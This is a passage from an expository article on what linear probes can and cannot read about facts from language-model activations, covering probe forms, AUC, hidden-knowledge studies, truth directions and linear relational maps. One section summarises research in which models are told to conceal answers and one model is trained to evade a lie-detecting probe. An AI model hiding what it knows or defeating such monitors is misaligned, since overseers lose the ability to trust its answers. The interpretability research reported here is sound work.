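# Limits of linear probes for reading factual knowledge from neural network activations

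## Probes, activations and facts

A linear probe is a small model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, usually to find out whether those activations encode some property of the input in a simple form. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the network unchanged. The probe may simply multiply each number in the activation by a weight, sum the results and add a constant. Researchers can use probes to study what a large language model has learned about the world without relying on what it writes. How well this works is disputed, partly because people use "reading a fact" to describe quite different tasks.

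Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Classifiers trained on word vectors are slightly older. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the technique in language processing, Belinkov (2021) traces them to two papers from 2015 and collects the objections raised since then.

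### From a prompt to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probability that each token comes next.

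Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", an example from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. That makes four positions. At every position, layer ℓ adds two things to the vector that arrives from the layer below:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time, and it often retrieves facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. In GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Hernandez and colleagues mainly studied, an activation is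 a list of 4,096 numbers. The model has 28 layers, so this short prompt yields 112 activations.

Of the four positions, "Davis" and "the" matter most. At "Davis", the last token of the subject, the early layers accumulate facts associated with the name, such as the trumpet and a birth in Alton, Illinois. According to Hernandez and colleagues, by about halfway through the layers the vector there contains everything the model needs to predict a fact about Davis. But attention in these models doesn't include later tokens, so this vector is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention instruments or birthplaces. The relation enters later, at "plays the", and the upper layers at "the" assemble the answer until the last activation there decodes to "trumpet".

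The choice of position therefore matters. A probe on "Davis" must have the relation built into its own weights, while a probe on a late layer at "the" may recover little beyond the word the model is about to output anyway.

### Three forms of linear probe

Write h for the activation. The simplest probe returns a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. This is a scalar readout. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained such readouts on statements like "The city of Chicago is in Canada", with high scores meaning "true". They used the activation over the closing full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

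A classifier has one list of weights and one constant per label. It computes a score for each label, such as trumpet, tuba or guitar, and returns the label with the highest score. If the weight lists are the rows of a matrix W and the constants form a vector b, the scores are Wh + b, and a softmax can turn them into probabilities. Alain and Bengio used this form. The labels have to be chosen before training, so a classifier with no row for the oboe will never return "oboe".

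A vector readout also computes Wh + b, but its output is a point in a space where each possible answer already has a vector of its own, and the nearest of those vectors gives the answer. Linear relational embeddings, which are maps of this kind with one map per relation, send the activation at "Davis" to an estimate of the final activation at "the"; the model's own output matrix then supplies the word vectors to match against. The algebra is less of a leap than it looks. Let U be the matrix of answer vectors and let "nearest" mean the largest dot product. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the scores are

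U(Wh + b) = (UW)h + Ub

which is one linear score per answer again, exactly as in a classifier. The difference lies in where U comes from. Nobody trains it for the probe, so the readout can return an answer that appeared in none of its training examples, provided that the answer has a vector.

Logistic regression chooses the w and b that make the training labels as probable as possible. This is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. Difference of means requires no optimisation. Its w is the average activation of the true examples minus the average of the false ones, and its cutoff is halfway between the two averages along that direction. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained both methods on the same fifty questions and found their accuracies within 2.1 percentage points of each other. Marks and Tegmark also found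 the methods about equally accurate, but altering activations along the difference-of-means direction changed the model's output more than altering them along the logistic regression direction.

### Verifying, selecting, producing

Most of the facts discussed here consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Reading such a fact from activations can mean any of three things.

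*Verifying* uses a prompt that already states the complete fact, so the probe only has to classify it as correct or incorrect, not produce an answer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) gave models a medical question with an answer attached and asked them to reply yes or no on whether the answer was correct. They trained a probe on the activation at the end of the question.

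*Selecting* starts from the subject, the relation and a set of candidate answers. A scalar readout can do this by scoring every candidate. Armstrong and colleagues placed each candidate after the question, ran the model once per candidate, and picked the one whose activation lay furthest along a "correctness" direction. That direction was the average displacement from wrong-answer activations to right-answer activations, and it gave 66.5% accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions in the model Gemma-2-2B. When they instead measured the displacement from no answer to the right answer, accuracy was 27.6%, because that direction had picked up the presence of an answer, correct or not. A classifier selects from a single activation without any candidate in the prompt, but its labels are still a list of candidates.

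*Producing* starts from the subject and the relation alone. For musical instruments, the gap between selecting and producing is small, because a list of every plausible answer would fit on a page. For "married to", the gap is very large. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that a full candidate list would contain about 8.2 billion people.

The same work has the clearest case of a probe selecting correct answers that the model does not generate. Gekhman and colleagues took about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models, and trained a linear probe to score question–answer pairs. Where the right answer was missing from the samples, they added it by hand. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not generated it once in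 1,000 attempts. They take this as evidence that the model holds knowledge it fails to express. That is a fair reading as a claim about selecting, but the right answer in these cases came from the dataset, so the result does not show that a probe could replace generation.

"Generation" also has two senses. In the ordinary sense, a model answers from its own prompt. It outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again, building an answer of any length. In the other sense, a language model receives activations from a different run as part of its input and puts their content into words. Barez and colleagues describe a model in this role as an activation decoder. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained general-purpose decoders, aiming to answer arbitrary questions about an activation in plain language. For example, someone could give such a decoder the vector at "Davis"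 and ask which instrument the person plays.

The model's own answer and an activation decoder's output both count as generative decoding, but they differ in how closely they compare with a probe. The model's answer draws on the whole prompt and every layer. An activation decoder can start from the same vector as the probe, which makes it the closer comparison, though it also uses the information in its own weights.

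### Accuracy and AUC

Two numbers recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of cases the readout gets right, and for a scalar readout it depends on a cutoff. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ordering. Here are some invented scores for six statements of the form "X plays the Y":

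| Subject | True object | Score | False object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | trumpet | 2.1 | tuba | 0.6 |
| Carol Jantsch | tuba | 0.9 | guitar | −0.3 |
| Cat Stevens | guitar | 0.4 | trumpet | −1.2 |

With the cutoff at zero, the probe wrongly accepts Davis on the tuba and gets the other five statements right, so its verification accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. AUC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. The three true and three false statements form nine pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because Stevens on the guitar (0.4) scores below Davis on the tuba (0.6). AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. The probe's selection accuracy is 100%, since the true object outscores the false one for each subject.

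Adding 1.5 to every score makes all six positive, so the probe accepts every statement and its accuracy at verifying drops to 50%. AUC and selection results do not change. A high AUC therefore shows that a probe ranks statements well, but not where to put the cutoff or whether the scores work as probabilities. Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were severely miscalibrated.

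AUC also compares scores across different subjects, which a selection task never does. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by measuring, within each question, the fraction of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The chance level for selection depends on the number of candidates, and is 50% with two and 2% with fifty.

### Present, accessible, used

If a probe for instruments fails, the activation may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph.

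For facts about named things, presence in the strict sense is a nearly worthless criterion. The name "Miles Davis" already determines the instrument, so a big enough lookup table could extract "trumpet" from the token vectors before the first layer has run. The layers make the fact more accessible. A fact is linearly accessible when a linear probe can recover it from the activation, which is a much stronger condition than presence. Hernandez and colleagues tested this directly and found that their linear maps matched the model's predictions far less often when applied to the subject's initial token vector than when applied to its activation some layers up.

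A probe's accuracy also depends on what the researcher trains it to predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Colour can be worked out from ownership and whose turn it is, but the rule reverses with every move, and a linear probe uses the same weights each time. The first result alone could have led researchers to conclude that the model did not track the board.

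Whether a model uses a piece of information is a separate question. It does if changing that information in the activation would change the output. Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing because the two are trained separately, so a probe's success shows a correlation and leaves open whether the model's own predictions depend on the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output the wrong one. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which concerns relations between a category and its parent, a probe could often recover the parent from Qwen3 14B reasonably well, but interventions along the corresponding directions shifted that model's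 word predictions only weakly.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, put part of this on a numerical scale. For each layer they compare two ways of predicting the correct next token, and score each by how far it lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of a baseline with no access to the activation:

D(ℓ) = baseline loss − loss of a trained linear probe

U(ℓ) = baseline loss − loss of the model's own output matrix, applied at layer ℓ

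The gap G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) is then information that a probe can decode but the model's output matrix does not yet express. In the untuned model they tested, D was positive from the early layers on, while U began below the baseline and caught up in later layers. They call U "used information", which overstates what it measures, because an early activation can strongly affect the final answer through later layers and still look like noise when decoded with the output matrix. Finding out whether the model depends on an activation requires changing it and seeing how the answer changes, if at all.

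## What a single score says about a fact

A scalar readout trained on true and false statements can check a fact that is already written down. It gives "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" a high score and "Miles Davis plays the tuba" a low one. It also returns a score for the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the", but that score doesn't identify the trumpet as the missing word.

### At most one bit

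Identifying one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits. That is 5.6 bits for a list of fifty instruments, about 10 for a thousand candidates, and about 33 for the 8.2 billion people someone might be married to. A true-or-false label contains at most one bit, so no score can carry more than one bit of information about it.

A true-or-false verdict provides a full bit of information only if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If a statement names a candidate picked at random from a thousand equally likely ones, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. Even an infallible verdict on that statement provides only about 0.011 bits on average, because it nearly always rules out just one candidate.

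Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness direction in a small Qwen model to score 1,999 question–answer pairs from a science test. Right answers averaged +0.0255 and wrong ones −0.0084, but the standard deviation was about 0.048, so the two groups overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.693. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a single score provides less than a tenth of a bit of information about whether the answer is right.

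Truth probes are trained on labels that distinguish only true from false. Because a score is a real number, a probe could instead be trained to encode particular answers, with w·h + b equal to 1 for trumpeters, 2 for tuba players and so on. This would require the activations to line the instruments up in order along a single direction, and the probe could choose only from a fixed list of numbered answers.

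A probe's verdicts can also be combined to identify an answer, as in the game of Twenty Questions. If each question halves the list of candidates, 33 questions are enough to identify any person on Earth. But the questions would have to be about groups of candidates ("the spouse's name comes before M in the alphabet"), and the activations would have to reflect whether these odd statements are true. Even then, if each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 33 are right only 18% of the time.

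The usual reply to the one-bit argument is that a probe can select an answer, not just verify one, if it scores every candidate and we take the highest. This can work well for a short list, but someone still has to supply the candidates and the model has to process each one, which is easy for four candidates but infeasible for 8.2 billion.

### How the odds change with a longer list

Suppose a list contains the right answer and 999 wrong ones, and the right answer has a 0.95 chance of outscoring any given wrong one. Each wrong answer then has a 0.05 chance of ranking above it, so on average about 50 wrong answers (999 × 0.05 = 49.95) score higher than the right one. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

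Suppose a probe scores the right answer above a wrong one in 95% of comparisons, and each question has 999 wrong answers. Errors cluster by question because all 999 comparisons involve the same right answer, so a low score for that answer produces hundreds of errors and a high score produces few. If right and wrong scores follow bell curves of equal width, the right answer ranks first in about 19% of questions, and in half of all questions at most ten wrong answers outrank it. If the errors were independent, the right answer would almost never rank first (a chance of 0.95⁹⁹⁹).

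To bring the average number of wrong answers ahead below one, pairwise accuracy has to exceed 99.9%. A guarantee takes more. The chance that at least one wrong answer ranks higher can't exceed the average number that do, so a pairwise accuracy of at least

1 − δ / (number of wrong candidates)

ensures that the right answer comes first in all but a share δ of questions. With δ at 5%, the requirements are as follows.

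| Wrong candidates | Average number ahead at 0.95 pairwise accuracy | Wrong comparisons allowed for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 in 60 |
| 49 | 2.45 | 1 in 980 |
| 999 | 49.95 | 1 in 19,980 |
| 8.2 billion | 410 million | 1 in 164 billion |

The guarantee covers the worst case. With the two bell curves and 999 wrong candidates, at a pairwise accuracy of about 99% the right answer comes first half the time, and at about 99.98% it comes first 95% of the time. Either way, a pairwise accuracy that looks excellent for verification can be poor for selecting the right answer from a long list.

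Pairwise accuracy and top-ranked accuracy are easy to confuse. Armstrong and colleagues restate the AUC of 0.693 as the share of questions on which the right answer scores higher than all three alternatives, but that share is 61.1% in their own selection results for the same model and benchmark.

Pairwise accuracy also depends on which wrong answers are in the list. Gekhman and colleagues point out that for a question about someone's spouse, people drawn at random from the world's population would mostly be implausible answers, and almost any scoring method would rank them below the right one. Wrong answers that the model is likely to generate are harder to rank correctly, so Gekhman and colleagues built the list from answers the model generated.

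### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks a question's plausible answers. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K = share of (correct, wrong) pairs in which S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

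One study compared a linear probe with three output scores. P(a|q) is the probability that the model generates answer a when given question q, calculated as the product of the answer's token probabilities. The length-normalised version keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. P(True) comes from a separate prompt containing the question, a proposed answer and a request to judge whether the answer is correct.

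One of their examples shows how the measure works. They asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name. These are the scores for six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
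| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers form eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair, which counts as perfect knowledge by this definition. But its highest score is 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including both correct ones.

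The full study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Gekhman and colleagues chose their four relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unique. Besides the 1,000 random samples per question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. A larger model from another family graded the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 of these answers found its grading more than 99% accurate.

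The probe's unusual training set consisted of 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the set had instead pooled the model's right and wrong answers across many questions, which is the more obvious approach, the right answers would have come mostly from questions within the model's knowledge and the wrong ones from questions outside it. A probe could then succeed by detecting whether the model has knowledge of the topic, which would be little help in ranking several answers to one question.

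The probe had a higher average K than any output score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

P(True) was the best output score in every case. Both P(True) and the probe have an advantage over generation because the model is shown the candidate answer. Part of what looks like knowledge hidden from the output is therefore the ordinary difference between recognising an answer and recalling it, and in Llama, P(True) already captures most of that difference. The gap between the probe and the output also depends on which output scores are compared. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) develops this objection using the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO.

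### The answer that someone had to add

In 56% of the questions, all of the model's generated answers were wrong. In 64%, the reference answer was missing from the samples, and Gekhman and colleagues added it each time. The second figure is higher because the model sometimes generated a correct paraphrase instead. These additions account for every case in which the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model never generated. Such cases make up 9% of questions, or 7.2% counting only those where the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%.

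The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, which made up 56% of all questions. For the rest of those questions, the probe ranked at least one of the model's wrong answers above the right one, even though the right one was included among the answers to be scored.

What can the probe do without this help? Gekhman and colleagues let it choose among the 1,000 sampled answers and counted how often its choice was correct, in per cent:

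| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, right answer added by hand | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Ranking with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. The absolute gain was only 2.5 percentage points and required generating a thousand extra answers per question. Probe ranking was 1.4 points more accurate than taking the most probable sample. These gains are enough to make sampling plus probe ranking a candidate remedy for the limits of both methods. Adding the right answer by hand brings accuracy to 32.0%, which Gekhman and colleagues interpret as potential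 that the model can't realize because it fails to generate those answers.

The bottom row points to a second shortfall, this one in the probe. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were lucky guesses, in which case there was no knowledge for a probe to find. The length of the lists probably contributes as well, because a probe can put most pairs in a better order and still leave a wrong answer at the top. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained just one point from probe ranking, while Llama, with the smallest gap, gained 3.3.

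### Recognising an answer the model withholds

Needing a list of candidate answers is less of a limitation when the task supplies one, as a multiple-choice exam does. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) uses the supplied options to read answers that a model is hiding. The idea comes from the Concealed Information Test, a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

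Dingeto's version puts a question and all of its options into one prompt and reads the activation at the last token of each option. The readout's direction is an average over questions that the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to lie:

w = average of (activation at the correct option − mean activation at the distractors)

For a new question, the method takes the option whose activation has the largest dot product with w as the recognised answer. The subtraction is the same as in the correctness direction of Armstrong and colleagues, but the options share a prompt, so the model runs only once per question. No cutoff is needed because the method only compares options within the same question. Ten labelled questions were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.82 in Gemma-2-9B.

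Dingeto then instructed eight models from five families to answer questions incorrectly. The readout still identified the correct option with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, where chance was 0.25. Its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40 on questions outside the models' knowledge, so it wasn't just picking the most plausible-sounding option. Moving the activation of a wrong option along w made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size, so w has some influence on the model's answer.

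These accuracies don't show that a probe can recover more knowledge than generation can. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly when asked to answer honestly, so honest generation would score 100% on the same questions, 13 to 30 points above the probe. The readout is useful when honest generation is unavailable. It also helps distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that no longer has it. After Dingeto used a technique for erasing hazardous knowledge on Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. But the readout is not robust to deliberate evasion. When Dingeto trained a model to evade it, recognition fell to the baseline while the model kept its ability to answer.

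Open questions have no options to contrast, so Dingeto had to create them. For trivia questions, Dingeto sampled answers from the model, both with and without pressure to conceal, treated each distinct string as a candidate, and placed each one in a short template after the question. The readout identified the correct candidate 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the most common sampled answer and 42% for chance.

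A chance rate of 42% implies very short lists, typically of two or three candidates. The test also included only questions for which the model had produced at least one correct and one wrong answer. When the model was trained to conceal answers instead of answering honestly, the readout reached 74%, but a method that used only the candidates' text reached 68%. Dingeto therefore bases the free-form claim on a different measurement, the strength of the highest recognition score. This separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.776, but it does not identify the concealed answer.

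A similar attempt by Armstrong and colleagues failed (their paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*). They sampled five answers to each trivia question and chose among them with a direction fitted on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of greedy decoding, although picking a correct answer whenever one was sampled would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to a mismatch in format, since the science answers were short phrases and the generated ones were often whole sentences. That is plausible, and Dingeto's fixed template may avoid the problem, but they did not test the explanation by fitting the direction on answers in the right format, which they left to future work.

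### One truth direction or many

The failure on trivia raises a wider problem. If every kind of fact needs its own direction, even verifying a fact requires first having labelled examples of the right kind. Early evidence on whether one direction would be enough was mixed. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* encouraged that hope, because probes trained on one set of simple statements often carried over to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper among the encouraging results in its introduction, but among the mostly negative ones in its literature review. It also notes that Levinstein and Herrmann, working with similar statements, saw accuracy drop by roughly 20% when they merely introduced negations.

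Azizian and colleagues tested probes on seven question sets: three on general factual recall, one on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on arithmetic. Three models answered the questions, another model marked the answers, and a logistic regression probe learned to predict the marks from the activation at the end of each answer. They then applied each probe to every other set.

Most transfers between datasets failed, but probes trained on any one of the factual recall sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on the other two. The failures involved the biology and arithmetic sets. For reading ordinary facts, this result is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests.

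The geometric claim in that title is also somewhat strong. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call values below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which includes any angle above 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Similarity predicted transfer, but with a correlation of 0.59 it accounted for only 35% of the variation.

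Armstrong and colleagues report lower cosines, mostly under 0.17, between directions for science questions, biology exam questions and questions about popular misconceptions. Here too, the cosine between two directions is an unreliable guide to whether one will work on the other's questions. In the small Qwen model, the science direction was nearly perpendicular to the biology direction, yet it beat the model's own probabilities on biology questions by 20 percentage points. The biology direction did not improve on those probabilities. The study had only 10 to 30 labelled examples per exam subject, so the low cosine may reflect a badly estimated direction more than a separate representation of truth.

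Training on a mixture of tasks could help if the mixture includes the task being tested. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their sets, it came close to the specialised probes. Accuracy dropped substantially when they trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, and more elaborate nonlinear probes did no better.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also found that joint training works despite poor transfer between pairs of domains, and they conclude that general truth directions exist. Azizian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much the same pattern. They noticed that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training. To see why this matters, take a direction w₁ that sorts facts and a direction w₂ that sorts sums. The combined probe gives a fact the score

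(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + w₂·h

If the second term is about the same for true and false facts, the combined probe separates them as well as w₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it separates true and false sums as well as w₂ alone. A probe can therefore succeed on every training task by combining separate directions, which would not help on a new task.

Ying and colleagues, however, isolated directions that served all domains, only a few or just one by removing selected directions from the activations. They predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) using a cosine measure that accounts for how widely the activations spread along each direction. A range from general to specialised directions fits the combined results better than either extreme, although specialised directions changed the model's output more effectively in their experiments.

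Dingeto's readout is among the more general ones. A direction fitted on questions about hazardous topics reached an accuracy of 0.815 on general exam questions and 0.900 on science questions, and every such transfer came within 0.05 of the accuracy of a direction fitted on the target set. This may conflict less than it seems to with the results of Azizian and colleagues, because all of Dingeto's sets were multiple-choice, and the contrast between options cancels whatever is peculiar to a question or topic. Azizian and colleagues compared single answers across different questions, a design that Gekhman and colleagues avoided because a probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the topic. The signs that a model knows a topic could easily differ between trivia and algebra. No one has yet run both methods on the same data, so this explanation remains a guess.

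A probe's score also depends on the layer, the task and the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes both the directions and how well they transfer. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) concluded that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills. Servedio et al. (2025) object that much of the earlier work relied on artificial statements, which differ from the errors models make in their own text.

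When a probe transfers poorly to new tasks, its score cutoff can let through too many wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on tasks absent from training. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but in a fifth of cases they accepted 69% or more. A cautious method of setting the cutoff lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

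### Statements that are neither true nor false

Using a single score assumes that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line. Contrast-consistent search, a method of finding a truth direction without labels, builds in this assumption by training the probe to make the scores of a statement and its negation add up to one. But a model may have no basis for accepting either the statement or its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this case in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

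Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They added a third group about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which no model can have learned to be true or false. Across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on the first two groups often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though the probes could abstain. A statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels was statistically credible.

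Their alternative trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and converts the three scores into probabilities. It also uses every token, not just the last, since the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" cannot be determined until the final word. This method classified statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better to the other topics. The directions for true and false were not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be 1 if they lay on one line and 2 if they were entirely separate, was 1.93.

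The comparison favours the three-way method to some extent, because that method was trained on invented statements and the two-way probes weren't. It might also have learned to spot made-up names rather than to detect that the model lacks support for a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements need checking against more natural gaps in knowledge. Still, the result is directly relevant to ranking. Most candidates for an obscure person's spouse will be names about which the model has no evidence either way, and a two-way probe may give some of them confident scores.

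Researchers must still decide which statements to label true. For example, it is unclear whether to count it as true that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how much such decisions matter. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from false, fictional and invented ones and from random noise. Then they moved one group, for instance the invented statements, to the "true" side, retrained the probe, and counted the factually true statements that the original probe had accepted but the retrained one rejected.

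Across 21 models, the typical loss stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. Relabelling invented statements often caused at least as much loss as relabelling fictional ones. The losses were largest for word definitions, where statements such as "A violin is a string" are already borderline.

Dies and colleagues also tested an equivalent change through prompting, by placing 100 statements from the relabelled group before each question. With invented statements in the prompt, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, and between 49% and 67% of those about words. The probe's classifications look far more stable, but the prompt changes the activations themselves, while relabelling changes only the line that the probe draws through them.

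## Reading relations with a linear map

A true-or-false score requires someone to supply the answers to be scored. A linear relational embedding (LRE), which maps the activation at "Davis" to an estimate of the model's final activation, works without a list of candidates. The researcher still has to choose the relation in advance, since a map for instruments won't return Davis's birthplace.

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed around 2000 that neural networks could represent facts using vectors for entities and matrices for relations. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether ordinary language models behave as if they used this scheme, even though they were not designed to use it.

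### From slopes to a map

Let s be the activation at the subject's last token, at some chosen layer, and let o be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt. If the prompt stays fixed, o is a function of s, written o = F(s). We can evaluate F for a different s by replacing the activation at that token with the new vector and running the remaining layers. F as a whole is far from linear because it includes many layers of attention and MLPs.

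Over a small enough region, though, a smooth function is close to linear. The Jacobian J of F at a particular state s₁ is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the output changes as the j-th number in s changes. For GPT-J this table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so one prompt yields almost 17 million slopes. A first-order Taylor approximation uses them to predict the output for a nearby state s:

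F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J(s − s₁) = Js + [F(s₁) − Js₁]

The right-hand side is already a matrix times s plus a constant, but we can only expect it to be accurate near s₁. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed it for eight reference subjects and averaged the results:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Each prompt lists seven of the eight reference subjects with their objects and ends with the remaining subject, so that the model continues with an instrument rather than another plausible word. The averages are good estimates if the model's deviations from a linear map, and the slopes of those deviations, cancel out across subjects.

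Hernandez and colleagues distinguish their method from probing because they don't train W or b on correct answers. But the map has the same form as a trained vector readout, so its successes and failures are also evidence about what weighted sums of an activation can recover.

### Why the slope needs scaling

W turns out to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by adding up the true slopes along the straight line between two subjects' states. The real change was about 2.5 times what W predicted for the sport an athlete plays, and about 4.2 times for capital cities. They correct for this by multiplying W by a number β greater than 1:

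o ≈ βWs + b

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong without β. Suppose that s and o have two entries each, and that the first entry of o is the score for "trumpet" and the second the score for "guitar". For a subject at (x, y), let the model compute

F(x, y) = (3 + g(x), 1 + g(y)), where g(z) = 2z − z³/2

The curve g is steep around zero and much flatter near 1 and −1. If Miles Davis is at (1, −1) and Cat Stevens is at (−1, 1), the model's final state is (4.5, −0.5) for Davis and (1.5, 2.5) for Stevens, since g(1) = 1.5 and g(−1) = −1.5. The model therefore gives the right instrument for both.

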